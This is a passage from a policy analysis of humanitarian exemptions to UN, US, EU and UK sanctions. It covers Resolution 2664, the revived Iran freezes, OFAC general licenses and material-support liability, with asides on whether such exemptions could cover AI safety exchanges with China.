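Renewing the Sudan sanctions was harder. The United States wanted to extend the arms embargo from Darfur to the whole country, which Russia and China opposed. According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council approves technical rollover of Sudan sanctions* (2026), the Council extended the existing measures, including the asset freeze, for only four weeks in September to gain time. Ali's *UN Security Council extends Sudan sanctions for two months* (2026) reports that the Council added two more months in October, to December 11.

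The negotiators did not have to settle anything about aid in these votes, because under paragraph 4 the exemption continues with each renewed freeze. If the exemption had needed its own renewal, it would have come up for a vote twice in a month during a dispute about weapons. If the Sudan freeze lapses, aid agencies will no longer need the exemption, because there will be no freeze for them to breach.

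A permanent member could, in theory, refuse to renew an asset freeze unless the others agreed to drop the exemption. But this threat would make little sense for a government that wants to cut off every payment to an armed group, because carrying it out would release the group's own money.

### How two years became indefinite

The exemption had no expiry date except under the 1267 regime, where it was limited to two years. As the expiry on December 9, 2024 approached, its supporters were in the same position as supporters of the Syrian crossing. They needed nine votes to renew it, and Russia could veto.

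Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution Extending the Application of Resolution 2664* (2024) follows the negotiations. Switzerland and the United States circulated a short draft on November 21 that extended the exemption indefinitely and repeated that monitoring mattered. Many members supported it. Russia apparently asked for four changes:

- another two-year limit
- stronger wording on monitoring
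- a passage on aid diversion
- a passage on unilateral sanctions

The drafters kept the indefinite term but added wording the Council had already accepted in 2022, including the request to minimize benefits to listed people. They then put the text "under silence," meaning it would count as agreed unless somebody objected by a deadline. Russia objected, repeated its demand for a two-year limit and asked for more language on diversion.

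In the third draft, the drafters gave Russia some of the wording it wanted but not the time limit. They added the passage on front organizations, put "eliminate" into the request about benefits, and asked the Emergency Relief Coordinator to report on how aid affected the people who received it. They included nothing on unilateral sanctions. This time nobody objected, and on December 6 all fifteen members voted for what became Resolution 2761.

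After the vote, Russia's representative, Anna Evstigneeva, called it "gratifying" that the text included elements Russia had proposed, according to the verbatim record, *General issues relating to sanctions* (UN Security Council, 2024). She again complained about secondary sanctions. China's Geng Shuang welcomed the indefinite term because it would give aid organizations more certainty, although China had been among the doubters in 2022.

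Russia gave up more than it gained in the wording. Another two-year limit would have let it ask for more in 2026, but now it needs nine votes to change anything. We can only guess why Russia agreed. Isolation alone doesn't explain it, since Russia had vetoed the Syrian renewal the year before, when thirteen members voted for it. The exemption's first two years may have made it harder to attack. The US representative told the Council that his government had seen "no concrete evidence of significant aid diversion" to sanctioned groups, and Russia did not cite a case that contradicted him.

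The two-year limit made the exemption acceptable to members who might have rejected a permanent one, and it gave them time to look for abuse. It also forced a review, which the standing exemption no longer guarantees. If evidence of large-scale diversion emerged, a single permanent member could block any attempt to tighten or repeal the exemption.

The timing of the vote was lucky. The Council had planned to vote on December 9 but moved the meeting forward because the negotiators finished early. On December 8 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an armed group on the 1267 list, took Damascus and drove out Assad. Aid agencies then had to deal with a national government run by people under UN sanctions. Negotiations would have been harder on December 9, with a listed group in charge of a capital and the exemption hours from expiring, though the Council might still have reached the same agreement.

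### The Iran sanctions that came back

In September 2025, UN sanctions on Iran that the Security Council had lifted under a 2015 nuclear deal came back into force. They included asset freezes first imposed between 2006 and 2010. This was a difficult test of the exemption, because the Council had not written Resolution 2664 with revived freezes in mind.

The freezes came back through the snapback, a mechanism the negotiators of the 2015 deal designed to get around the veto. They expected that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China might protect it by vetoing new sanctions. Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect, therefore let any participating state complain that Iran was not keeping its commitments. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within thirty days to continue the sanctions relief. The United States, Britain or France could veto the continuation, so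 Russia and China could not block the sanctions from returning.

Galbraith calls such a clause a trigger termination and divides it into three parts: who can trigger it, what they must believe or prove first, and how long it takes to have effect. Under Resolution 2231, a single state could trigger termination if it believed another had seriously failed to meet its commitments, and the effect took thirty days. Galbraith thinks triggers make resolutions easier to adopt because members feel less trapped by them. But she recommends a higher threshold in most cases, and the possible trigger-holders she mentions include two permanent members acting together and a majority of the Council.

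Britain, France and Germany complained on August 28, 2025. On September 19, only four Security Council members voted to keep Iran's sanctions relief, with nine against and two abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*), so the Western members did not need their vetoes. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the deadline failed by the same count (FDD, *UN Security Council Rejects Late Effort to Extend Iran Sanctions 'Snapback' Deadline*, 2025). The sanctions returned on September 27.

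Resolution 2664 has no equivalent of the snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal, which let a single government trigger the return of UN sanctions. With such a clause, one government unhappy about one diverted convoy could have ended the exemption for everyone. Negotiators of a standing exemption for AI safety exchanges can expect a request for a similar clause, probably from whichever government trusts the other less.

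### Does the exemption cover revived freezes?

A strict reader of the snapback's wording could conclude that the freezes on Iran came back without the general exemption for aid. Under Resolution 2231, the old sanctions apply "in the same manner as they applied before the adoption of this resolution" in July 2015, when that exemption did not exist. AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025) reports that the UN Secretary-General's office used nearly the same words when it confirmed the sanctions' return.

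The stronger argument is that the exemption covers a revived freeze, whether that freeze counts as old or new. If it is old, paragraph 1 of Resolution 2664 covers it, because the Council exempted aid from its asset freezes regardless of their date. Paragraph 1 also overrides any earlier resolution that conflicts with it, and the Iran sanctions resolutions and Resolution 2231 are all earlier. If the revived freeze counts as new or renewed, the exemption applies by default under paragraph 4 unless the Council explicitly decides otherwise. When the Council adopted Resolution 2231 in 2015, it can hardly have explicitly decided against an exemption that it created in 2022.

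The exemption probably applies to Iran, although one could argue that the snapback clause is a special rule and that special rules normally survive general ones. The Council expressly kept the separate exemption for Afghanistan in paragraph 4 and limited the exemption for the 1267 regime in paragraph 2. Because it made no such provision for Iran, it probably did not intend to treat Iran differently, though a cautious bank might want more certainty.

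It is less clear how states have applied the exemption. HFW's *Re-imposition of UN Sanctions on Iran* (2025), a law firm's briefing for companies that trade with Iran, describes how Britain and the EU quickly restored the UN measures. Britain issued four general licenses along with them, one for the Shah Deniz energy project and three for winding down business with Iranian banks and other firms, but none for aid. The British government may have regarded aid as already exempt or may not have considered the question. No government appears to have announced a position on whether Resolution 2664 covers the revived freezes.

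The answer matters to anyone delivering aid in Iran because the parties under the UN freeze include Iranian banks and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force with large business interests. After an earthquake, a relief agency might have to buy cement from a company the Guards own, which would breach the freeze under the strict reading.

### When permanent members deny that the sanctions exist

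Russia and China reject the revival. At a Council meeting on June 9, 2026, Russia's representative argued that the European complaint had never been valid and that the sanctions had expired for good in October 2025. Russia said the Iran sanctions committee "ceased to exist in 2015," according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026). The American representative complained that two members had blocked the committee's quarterly report. The veto doesn't apply to procedural votes, so Russia couldn't block the meeting when it tried. It lost by eleven votes to two, with two abstentions, according to United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

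Under UN law, the dispute makes little difference to aid payments. Russia and China believe no UN freeze on Iran is in force, so in their view an aid agency needs no exemption. Britain and France believe a freeze is in force, but they are also bound by Resolution 2664, which probably exempts the payment. The agency has a legal problem only in a country that accepts the revival and also believes the freezes returned exactly as they stood in 2015.

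Measures that need the committee's agreement fare much worse. The committee can't extend the exemption to more organizations or publish guidance for nervous banks while two of its members deny that the committee exists. A charity that needed its permission to ship restricted equipment would probably wait indefinitely. The dispute has also affected other sanctions regimes. Russia accused European members of delaying the choice of chairs for the Council's sanctions committees by insisting that the list include the Iran committee.

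The standing exemption does not need a working committee, because nobody has to approve each payment. This helps in a crisis, when governments may stop agreeing even on who runs the meetings. The voting rule can also prevent the Council from repealing the text. But a permanent member that can deny the existence of a sanctions regime could also deny that an exemption applies, and the other members have no practical way to overrule it.

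The voting rule also has no effect on US sanctions. Washington suspended Iran licenses in 2026 without needing a single vote at the UN.

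## The US general licenses and how easily they can be withdrawn

OFAC announced the US version of the humanitarian exemption on December 20, 2022, effective the next day. The Security Council had adopted Resolution 2664 eleven days before the announcement. The Treasury press release, *Treasury Implements Historic Humanitarian Sanctions Exceptions* (2022), describes the US version as a "standardized baseline set of authorizations." Before then, OFAC had written aid licenses for only some sanctions regimes, often after a crisis had begun.

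### Four licenses

OFAC made the change in two rules. One added a license for NGOs and a license for food and medicine to 29 parts of its regulations, each covering roughly one sanctions regime (OFAC, 2022). The companion rule, *Addition of General Licenses for the Official Business of the United States* (OFAC, 2022), added or updated licenses for the US government and certain international organizations.

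| License | What it allows | Parts of the regulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US government business | Official work by federal employees, grantees and contractors | 25 |
| International organizations | Official work by UN bodies, development banks, the Red Cross and a few others | 29 |
| NGO activities | Non-commercial work for civilians in six fields | 29 |
| Food, medicine and medical devices | Supplies for the personal use of someone under an asset freeze | 29 |

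The government license is the most permissive because it does not restrict payments to "blocked" persons, OFAC's term for anyone under an asset freeze. The Charity & Security Network points out that the license also covers an NGO spending a US grant. An NGO that loses its grant has to rely on the stricter NGO license. Many NGOs lost their grants in 2025, when the Trump administration canceled most US foreign aid programs.

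OFAC decides separately for each sanctions regime which international organizations its general licenses cover. The list for Burma, for example, includes the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, but the list for terrorism sanctions does not.

The food and medicine license is much narrower than its name suggests. It lets someone give a blocked individual insulin or groceries, but sending a shipload of wheat requires another permission.

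### The terms of the NGO license

TURBOFAC's *Authorizing certain transactions in support of nongovernmental organizations' activities* (2023), a commentary for sanctions lawyers, finds the NGO licenses "substantively identical across programs," so the one in the terrorism regulations can stand for the rest. An NGO that is not itself blocked may carry out transactions "ordinarily incident and necessary" to "non-commercial activities designed to directly benefit the civilian population." The work must fall into one of six fields:

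- humanitarian projects that meet basic needs
- democracy building
- education, including international exchanges
- non-commercial development projects
- environmental protection
- disarmament programs, peacebuilding and conflict prevention

The license does not cover a transfer of funds if the sender has "knowledge or reason to know that the intended beneficiary" is blocked. OFAC made an exception for taxes, fees, import duties, permits and public utility services.

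In several ways this goes further than the UN text. It applies to autonomous US sanctions, including those on Belarus, Nicaragua and drug traffickers, where the UN has no asset freeze at all. Democracy building and most environmental work would be hard to fit under "basic human needs." And OFAC did not require NGOs to have public funding or a place in a UN response plan. The Belgian charity that runs a clinic under M23 could therefore stay out of every UN cluster and still pay M23's business tax in dollars. (It isn't American, but OFAC says that foreigners do not risk US sanctions for doing what the licenses allow Americans to do.)

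The US license for NGOs is narrower than Resolution 2664 in one way. If the only cement in town belongs to a blocked company, the resolution lets a charity buy it when the purchase is necessary for aid. The US license does not, because the payment is neither a tax nor a utility bill. The charity would need a specific license, which OFAC grants case by case.

Some of the wording is also unclear. According to the Charity & Security Network, OFAC has never defined "ordinarily incident and necessary." The law firm Steptoe thinks the phrase "reason to know" may protect an NGO that made proper checks but still paid a blocked person by mistake, which would relax the usual strict liability. It found no such protection in the food and medicine license. Steptoe also notes that OFAC left the older NGO licenses for countries such as North Korea, Cuba and Iran largely unchanged. The North Korea license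 excludes education and development, and restricts partnerships with the government so heavily that most NGOs need a specific license anyway.

A US charity could argue that an AI safety workshop counts as "international exchanges" or "conflict prevention" under the NGO license. The regulations on weapons proliferation and on cyberattacks, under which some Chinese companies are blocked, both include this license. But OFAC might well doubt that a workshop directly benefits civilians, and the charity could not send the blocked company any money. The AI companies that employ many of the relevant researchers could not use the license because they are not NGOs. Government officials would have less difficulty, because the license for official business would cover talks that the US government wants to hold.

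Paragraph 4 of Resolution 2664 applies the UN exemption to future asset freezes by default, but a new US sanctions regime starts with no humanitarian licenses unless OFAC writes them. This is because a license lifts only the prohibitions it specifically refers to, according to the terrorism regulations in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. OFAC did write licenses for Sudan, and its list of current licenses includes three dated June 1, 2023, the day it first froze assets under a new presidential order. It could have omitted them, by oversight or by choice, without anyone else's agreement.

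### Four layers of legal protection

Aid under US sanctions has up to four layers of legal protection, and they differ greatly in strength.

| Layer | Who can remove the protection | How fast | Advance notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OFAC license | OFAC | Same day | None |
| Donation exemption in the emergency powers act | The president | Same day | Consultation with Congress where possible |
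| Trade Sanctions Reform Act | The president with Congress, or alone in hostilities | 60 days or more; same day in hostilities | Report to Congress 60 days ahead; none in hostilities |
| Resolution 2664 | The Security Council | However long it takes to find nine votes and avoid a veto | A draft resolution and a vote |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment, modification, or revocation* (1998) allows OFAC to amend, modify or revoke its licenses "at any time," except as other law provides. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and then wait before it takes effect. OFAC skipped these steps in December 2022 because its rules involve foreign affairs, and it could skip them again to withdraw the licenses. The terrorism regulations also allow OFAC's director to exclude any person or transaction from a license, so OFAC could cut off one NGO, or payments to one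 group, without changing the published text.

An NGO that kept operating after a license was revoked would risk a civil penalty of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a willful violation, its staff could get up to twenty years in prison. The NGO could challenge the revocation in court, but courts are slow and usually defer to the government on sanctions. Users of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, sued over its listing in 2022 and waited more than two years for an appeals court to rule in their favor. Most relief operations would close well before a case that long was decided.

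Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president freeze assets after declaring a national emergency. Congress exempted donations of articles such as food, clothing and medicine that are meant to relieve human suffering. Because the exemption is part of the statute, OFAC cannot revoke it, but the president can override it by determining that the donations would seriously impair his ability to deal with the emergency, that someone coerced the donor or recipient, or that the donations would endanger US forces in or near combat.

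Presidents make the first of these determinations routinely, often in the same order that creates the sanctions. George W. Bush did so in his terrorism sanctions order of September 23, 2001. The resulting regulation bars donations to blocked persons even "to relieve human suffering," unless OFAC authorizes them, and it applies to every group the government has since added under that order. The exemption is also limited to goods, so it would not cover a checkpoint toll or a nurse's wages even if no president had overridden it.

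The Trade Sanctions Reform Act of 2000, which protects exports of food, medicine and medical devices, is much harder to get around. To restrict these exports to a foreign country or entity, the president must report to Congress sixty days ahead, and Congress must pass a joint resolution of approval. The restriction ends after two years unless Congress renews it. The act covers only unilateral sanctions, so it does not apply to restrictions the Security Council has ordered. The president can also act without Congress against a country or group that US forces are fighting or are about to fight.

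Congress narrowed the 2000 act a year later in the USA PATRIOT Act, providing that it does not limit penalties for unlawful exports to listed terrorist groups, drug traffickers and weapons proliferators. As a result, the strongest layer of legal protection is missing where aid agencies are most likely to deal with a sanctioned armed group.

The act passed largely because American farmers wanted to sell grain to countries under sanctions. AI safety researchers have no comparable lobby, but the act shows that Congress can make a president wait.

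Resolution 2664 binds the United States only where a UN asset freeze applies. The UN has such a freeze in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so if OFAC revoked the NGO license in its regulations on that country, the United States would probably be violating international law unless it permitted the aid in some other way.

Even then, an aid agency could probably not enforce the resolution in an American court. In *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976), a federal appeals court refused to let private citizens enforce a Security Council resolution on Namibia. Other governments could complain, but the United States would veto any Council action in response.

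A general license for AI safety exchanges would be even easier to withdraw, and OFAC could do so on the day a crisis began. Congress has not restricted sanctions on safety workshops as it has on grain sales, no UN resolution protects such workshops, and the donation exemption covers relief goods.

### The Houthis, listed three times

The Houthis (formally Ansarallah) control Yemen's capital and the areas where most Yemenis live. The United States has listed them as terrorists three times, once before OFAC issued the baseline licenses and twice after.

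Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the first listing of the Houthis on January 10, 2021, ten days before he left office. It took effect on January 19. OFAC issued four licenses that same day, covering the US government, international organizations, NGOs, and food and medicine, so aid agencies had no time to study them. Mark Lowcock, then the UN's humanitarian chief, had already warned the Security Council that licenses would not prevent a famine, because Yemen imports nearly all its food through commercial traders, who were likely to pull out. The Biden administration reversed the listing in February.

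The second listing came after the Houthis began attacking ships in the Red Sea. On January 17, 2024, the State Department announced that it would list the group as a Specially Designated Global Terrorist, which brings an asset freeze under the 2001 order. Although no law required a delay, the department put off the listing's effect by thirty days, to February 16, so that officials could explain the rules to aid groups, shippers and banks.

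This time the baseline licenses were already in the terrorism regulations and applied to the Houthis automatically, so OFAC could concentrate on the trade that Lowcock had worried about. It issued separate licenses for commercial food and medicine, telecommunications and mail, personal remittances, fuel, and the operation of ports and airports. According to OFAC's guidance, a further license covered other countries' diplomatic missions to Yemen.

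President Trump ordered the third listing on January 22, 2025, and it took effect in early March. This time the State Department also put the Houthis on the separate list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations, which carries heavier criminal penalties. On March 5 OFAC reissued all six special licenses, because that list has its own part of the regulations and a license has to refer to that part. The baseline NGO license was already included in it.

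All of the six special licenses except the one for fuel were still on OFAC's list in June 2026. In March 2025 OFAC narrowed the fuel license to cargoes already loaded, which ships could unload until April 4, and then let it expire. Later that April the Treasury sanctioned ships for delivering fuel to Houthi ports. Within about a month, without changing any baseline license, OFAC had ended an authorization that hospitals with diesel generators had depended on, at least indirectly.

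Trump also weakened the NGO license without amending it. In the January order, he told officials to review the groups that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) worked with in Yemen, and to end funding for any that had paid government bodies under Houthi control. The license expressly allows NGOs to pay taxes and fees to a blocked authority, but after the order an NGO could lose its grant for making such a payment.

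The baseline licenses worked both times the same group was suddenly listed, because they applied without anyone having to draft or negotiate them. The measures that officials designed for Yemen, such as the thirty-day delay and the fuel license, depended on the administration in office.

### Material support

The 2025 listing exposed aid workers to prosecution for a crime that did not apply under the 2024 listing. Under section 2339B of the US criminal code, anyone who knowingly gives "material support or resources" to a Foreign Terrorist Organization can go to prison for up to twenty years, or for life if someone dies as a result. Material support includes money, transport, lodging, training and expert advice. Congress excluded medicine and religious materials but not food. The accused must know that the organization is on the list or engages in terrorism, but need not intend to help it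 commit violence.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a listed organization, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the government could prosecute such teaching, partly because it might free up the organization's resources for violence.

An OFAC license probably does not protect anyone from this charge. The NGO license authorizes only "transactions prohibited by this part," meaning OFAC's own regulations, and a note under it states that users must still comply with other laws. Section 2339B gives the Treasury the limited power to authorize banks to release funds that belong to a listed organization. The Secretary of State, with the Attorney General's agreement, can approve training, expert advice and the supply of personnel. Congress did not clearly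 give anyone the power to approve a cash payment by an aid worker.

OFAC's regulations allow an NGO to pay the Houthis a port fee to unload flour. A prosecutor could still argue that the NGO knowingly gave currency to a Foreign Terrorist Organization, which is what Congress prohibited.

The NGO would have a good defense, because courts are reluctant to punish people who reasonably relied on the government's assurance that their conduct was legal, and OFAC published its assurance in the Federal Register. But the NGO would have to make this defense at trial, and some courts accept it only if the official who gave the assurance had authority over the law in question. The Justice Department, not OFAC, enforces section 2339B. Prosecutors also have eight years to bring the charge, so a later administration with a different view of aid to Yemen might decide whether to prosecute.

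No prosecutor appears to have charged an aid group for work that an OFAC license covered. But the government can pursue aid groups over material support in other ways. In 2018 Norwegian People's Aid paid about $2 million to settle a claim that it had falsely certified to USAID that it had not supported terrorists. The claim concerned a youth project in Gaza and mine clearance in Iran, neither of which the United States had funded. Victims of terrorism can also sue those who supported the attackers, and OFAC cannot block those suits by issuing a license.

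The Charity & Security Network argued in 2023 that OFAC's guidance left this liability in place, and that aid groups and banks needed legally binding assurances. Only Congress could settle this, by adding a humanitarian exception to section 2339B.

This crime is a remote risk for AI safety exchanges with China, since no part of the Chinese government is on the list. But in 2019 the State Department listed Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, the first time it had listed part of another country's government. If it did the same to a Chinese military body, giving "expert advice" to that body's AI researchers could become a crime even with an OFAC license.

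### The licenses as of late 2026

OFAC does not appear to have narrowed any of the 2022 baseline licenses in the four years since it issued them. In June 2026 all four were still in the terrorism regulations in their original wording. Counsel Stack's *Authorizing Certain Transactions in Support of Nongovernmental Organizations' Activities* (2026) shows the NGO license in force for Foreign Terrorist Organizations in March, and eCFR's *Certain transactions in support of nongovernmental organizations' activities* (2026) shows it in force for South Sudan in August.

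The best evidence for the other regimes is *Latest Research System Updates* (2026), a sanctions research service's log of OFAC's actions. Through November 20, 2026, it lists no narrowing, suspension or revocation of a baseline license. The only entry that leaves some doubt is an October 2026 rule titled "Removing Duplicative Penalties Information and Reorganizing Certain Parts." The rule appears from its title to be administrative, but such rules can move or renumber a license.

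Some baseline licenses are no longer needed because the sanctions behind them ended. President Biden ended the Zimbabwe sanctions program in March 2024, and the log lists a July 2026 notice that the national emergency behind the Hong Kong sanctions had lapsed. A Syrian license outside the baseline also became unnecessary. According to Mr. Sanctions' blog post *August 24, 2026* (2026), OFAC revoked it that month because the United States had removed Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the group leading Syria's new government, from its terrorism list.

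The government's restraint explains this record better than the law does. The government gives up little by keeping the licenses, and an administration that wants to stop aid can cut the funding instead. OFAC can act quickly when it wants to end a license. On August 24, 2026, its *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) suspended five Iran licenses, including those for academic exchanges and conferences, and gave people using them fifteen days to wind down. The license for aid groups in Iran was not among the five.

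## The EU and UK exemptions and their expiry dates

The humanitarian exemption in the EU's counterterrorism sanctions, which cover Hamas and Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, ends on February 22, 2027 unless the member states agree unanimously to renew it. OFAC could withdraw the US exemption in a day, but no EU office has that power. The UK's main exemption has no expiry date, but it covers at most about half of the country's sanctions regimes.

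### How the EU copied the UN text

EU sanctions bind banks through regulations, which apply directly in every member state. Ministers from the 27 member states adopt these regulations in the Council of the EU (the EU Council).

The Council of the EU (2023) brought the UN exemption into EU law with Regulation 2023/331, adopted on February 14, 2023. It started with six sanctions regimes that only carry out UN decisions. Global Sanctions' *UN Humanitarian Exemption* lists them as the regimes on Somalia, the Central African Republic, Yemen, Haiti, Iraq and the murder of former Lebanese prime minister Rafiq Hariri.

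Six weeks later, *Council Regulation (EU) 2023/720* (2023) exempted aid from asset freezes under eight regimes in which the EU adds names to the UN's list, including those on Iran, Sudan, North Korea, and ISIL and Al-Qaida. The exemption also covers the names the EU added, although ICRC's *Unblocking aid* (2024) points out that the EU did not have to include them. Without this wider exemption, an aid agency could have paid a commander listed by the UN but not a deputy listed only by the EU.

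The exemption was already in the EU's Iran rules when the UN asset freezes returned in 2025, so a European bank can probably rely on it without deciding whether Resolution 2664 covers revived freezes.

The EU Council shortened the UN exemption for the "provision, processing or payment" of funds to "the making available of funds or economic resources." The shorter wording is probably no narrower in practice, since a bank that passes on a payment is helping to make funds available. The EU text is clearer about frozen assets. The Security Council left open whether a state must release fuel from a listed businessman's frozen depot. The EU Council lifted both the freeze and the ban on payments for aid, so an agency can presumably buy the fuel.

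In November 2023 the EU Council extended humanitarian exemptions to ten sanctions regimes that the EU imposes independently of the UN, according to Willkie's *EU adopts humanitarian exception applicable to 10 sanctions regimes* (2023). Nine concern countries, such as Myanmar, Venezuela and Nicaragua, and the tenth concerns cyberattacks. The cyberattack regime has included a Chinese technology company since 2020, but the exemption would not cover an AI safety workshop with the company's engineers.

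For these ten regimes, the Council of the EU (2023) also widened the list of organizations that can use the exemption. An aid group outside the UN system qualifies if it holds the EU's Humanitarian Partnership Certificate, which the EU gives to organizations it has vetted for funding, or if a member state has certified it. Member states' own aid agencies also qualify. An aid group that doesn't qualify can ask a national authority for permission.

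As of November 2024, Debarre counted humanitarian exemptions in 34 of the EU's 41 sanctions regimes, 31 of them copied from the resolution. Nobody appears to have published a newer count, and the total may have changed slightly since, because the EU Council creates and ends regimes fairly often.

### The exemption that expires

Most of these exemptions have no end date.

| EU sanctions | Exemption adopted | When the exemption ends |
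| --- | --- | --- |
| Six regimes that carry out UN decisions | February 2023 | No end date |
| Eight regimes with both UN and EU listings | March 2023 | No end date |
| Ten autonomous regimes | November 2023 | No end date, but regular reviews |
| Counterterrorism list | February 2024 | February 22, 2027 |

A review date puts an exemption at much less risk than an expiry date, because the exemption stays in force even if ministers miss the review.

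The EU Council put the Security Council's two-year limit for the 1267 regime only in the preamble of its regulation, not in the articles. If the UN exemption had lapsed in December 2024, the EU would have had to remove its own exemption to comply with UN law, but European banks would have stayed protected until it did.

The counterterrorism list is a separate, autonomous regime that dates from 2001. It includes Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the military wing of Hezbollah and the Kurdistan Workers' Party. The EU Council added an exemption on February 19, 2024, and Agence Europe reported that it would run for an initial twelve months. The Council may have set a time limit out of caution, since Hamas had attacked Israel four months earlier.

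The EU Council has renewed the exemption only once so far. On January 30, 2025, about three weeks before the exemption would have expired, the Council extended it by two years, to February 22, 2027, according to the announcement carried by IEU Monitoring (2025).

A year later ministers rewrote the counterterrorism rules, adding a travel ban and a power to freeze the assets of a group's leaders and associates. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/456* (2026) kept the exemption, with the wider list of organizations, and left the expiry date unchanged. The EU had added the Revolutionary Guard to its sanctions list a week earlier, and the exemption covered it from the first day. A relief agency in Iran can therefore buy cement from a company the Guards own without breaching this EU freeze, at least until February.

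Read literally, the companion law, *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/455* (2026), ends the wrong exemption. The humanitarian exemption is in paragraph 10 of Article 2, but the expiry clause refers to paragraph 8, which lets a listed person pay debts under old contracts. This is almost certainly a numbering mistake, and the regulation, which is what binds banks, refers to the right paragraph.

With less than three months to go, the EU Council does not appear to have announced another extension. (Syria offers some encouragement. The EU Council exempted aid from its Syria sanctions for six months after the earthquakes of February 2023, renewed the exemption several times and made it indefinite in February 2025.)

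### Twenty-seven vetoes

The EU treaties require unanimity for most foreign policy decisions, including sanctions. A government can abstain without blocking a decision, but a vote against blocks it. Any of the 27 governments can therefore stop an exemption from being renewed, as any of the five permanent members can in the Security Council.

If each government with a veto had a 1 percent chance of using it in a given vote, a renewal would pass 95 percent of the time with the Security Council's five vetoes (0.99⁵), but only 76 percent with the EU's 27 (0.99²⁷). Real governments don't decide independently, and few would want to be blamed for stopping aid, so the true odds are probably much better. But a government can hold up a vote for reasons unrelated to aid. In January 2025 Hungary delayed the renewal of the EU's Russia sanctions while it sought assurances about its energy supplies.

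The unanimity rule protects an EU exemption that has no end date, because every member government would have to accept its removal. The exemption in the Myanmar sanctions is one example. A government that wanted to remove it could threaten to block the sanctions' yearly renewal, but would risk losing the sanctions.

A government that objects to the counterterrorism exemption runs no such risk, because the freeze on that list has no end date. According to *Terrorism Regime* (2026), a notice from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, ministers must review the names at least every six months and kept the list in force on July 30, 2026. If they fail to agree on renewing the exemption in February 2027, aid agencies will lose it but Hamas will stay under the freeze, so a government that wanted stricter rules would only have to vote against renewal.

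Agencies would still have a fallback, because the regulation also lets a national authority approve humanitarian payments case by case, and this power doesn't expire. If the authority doesn't respond within five working days, permission is automatic, so it can't leave an application on hold as members of the UN's North Korea committee can. But it can delay this by asking for more information or more time, so approval may take longer than five working days.

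### Who enforces EU sanctions

Each national government enforces EU sanctions through its own office and with its own penalties. Under the counterterrorism regulation, German applicants go to the economics ministry, Belgian applicants to the foreign ministry and Maltese applicants to a sanctions board. The European Commission can take a government to court for failing to apply EU law, but it does not prosecute banks or charities.

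The authorities in each of the 27 member states can therefore interpret the same text differently. Prosecutors in two countries may disagree, for example, about whether a school supports "basic human needs." The EU's highest court can settle such a question for the whole EU, but usually only after a national court asks it to, which is too slow for a clinic waiting to pay its staff.

The regulation protects a bank that makes a prohibited payment if it did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking the rules. It also protects a bank that refuses a lawful payment in good faith, unless someone proves negligence, so it does little to discourage overcompliance.

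### The UK's exemption and its separate licenses

The UK acted five days before the EU. *The Sanctions (Humanitarian Exception) (Amendment) Regulations 2023* came into force on February 9, 2023, three days after a minister signed them. They did not need Parliament's approval first, although Parliament could have annulled them. A later minister might be able to repeal the exemption almost as fast, but doing so would breach the UK's obligations to the UN.

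The regulations amended fourteen regimes, all of which implement UN asset freezes. They include the Iran nuclear regime, which probably explains why Britain issued no separate license for aid when the UN freezes returned. The exemption also covers people and groups the UK has added to these regimes itself. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2023), the exemption has no end date except in the 1267 regime, where it has the same two-year limit as the UN's. Aid groups still treated the 1267 exemption as UK law in March 2025, after the two years had passed.

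The UK added a test that is not in the UN text. Whoever carries out an activity must believe that it is necessary for the aid and have no reasonable cause to suspect otherwise. Moving money counts as an activity, so a bank must believe this about its own transfer. This gives the bank a reason to ask the charity for documents, and perhaps to refuse the transfer if they are inadequate.

The UK differs more from the EU in its autonomous sanctions, which have no general exemption. In *Sanctions* (2024), a written answer to Parliament, Foreign Office minister Doughty put the number of regimes covered by the humanitarian exemption at nineteen, of which seven are UN regimes and twelve mix UN and UK measures. That is more than the fourteen in the 2023 regulations, perhaps because the minister counted differently. The UK has 36 regimes altogether, according to Foot Anstey's *Sanctions end use controls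 come into effect from 13 May 2026* (2026).

For the others, aid groups depend on narrower exceptions or on licenses from the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the Treasury office that enforces financial sanctions. OFSI issued its license for Israel, the Palestinian territories and Lebanon on November 14, 2023, more than five weeks after the war in Gaza began. The license covers only named organizations, the UN and "any UK funded person," according to Global Sanctions' *Charities & NGOs*.

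That condition can end a charity's protection in the middle of a project. The charity members of the Tri-Sector Group (2025), a forum of British officials, banks and charities, gave evidence to Parliament about programs that lose protection when UK money runs out and another donor takes over, even though the work and the payments to listed groups stay the same.

Licenses also need updating. In February 2026 OFSI had to amend its license for aid in Ukraine because one Russian bank had merged with another, as Mayer Brown's *UK Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) reports.

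Even specialists can lose track of which rules apply. The Tri-Sector Group's charities told Parliament that the UK had written the UN exemption into its main counterterrorism regulations, which cover Hamas, but those regulations are not among the fourteen that the government amended in 2023.

In its response to the International Development Committee's *Protection not permission* (2025), the government promised to close the gap with an exemption across the UK's autonomous sanctions "when parliamentary time allows." It does not appear to have introduced one by late 2026. Ministers amended all 36 regimes at once in spring 2026, but the changes that Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* describes concern exports, debts and reporting thresholds. A shortage of parliamentary time probably does not fully explain the delay, given how quickly ministers adopted the 2023 exemption.

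### One payment through two banks

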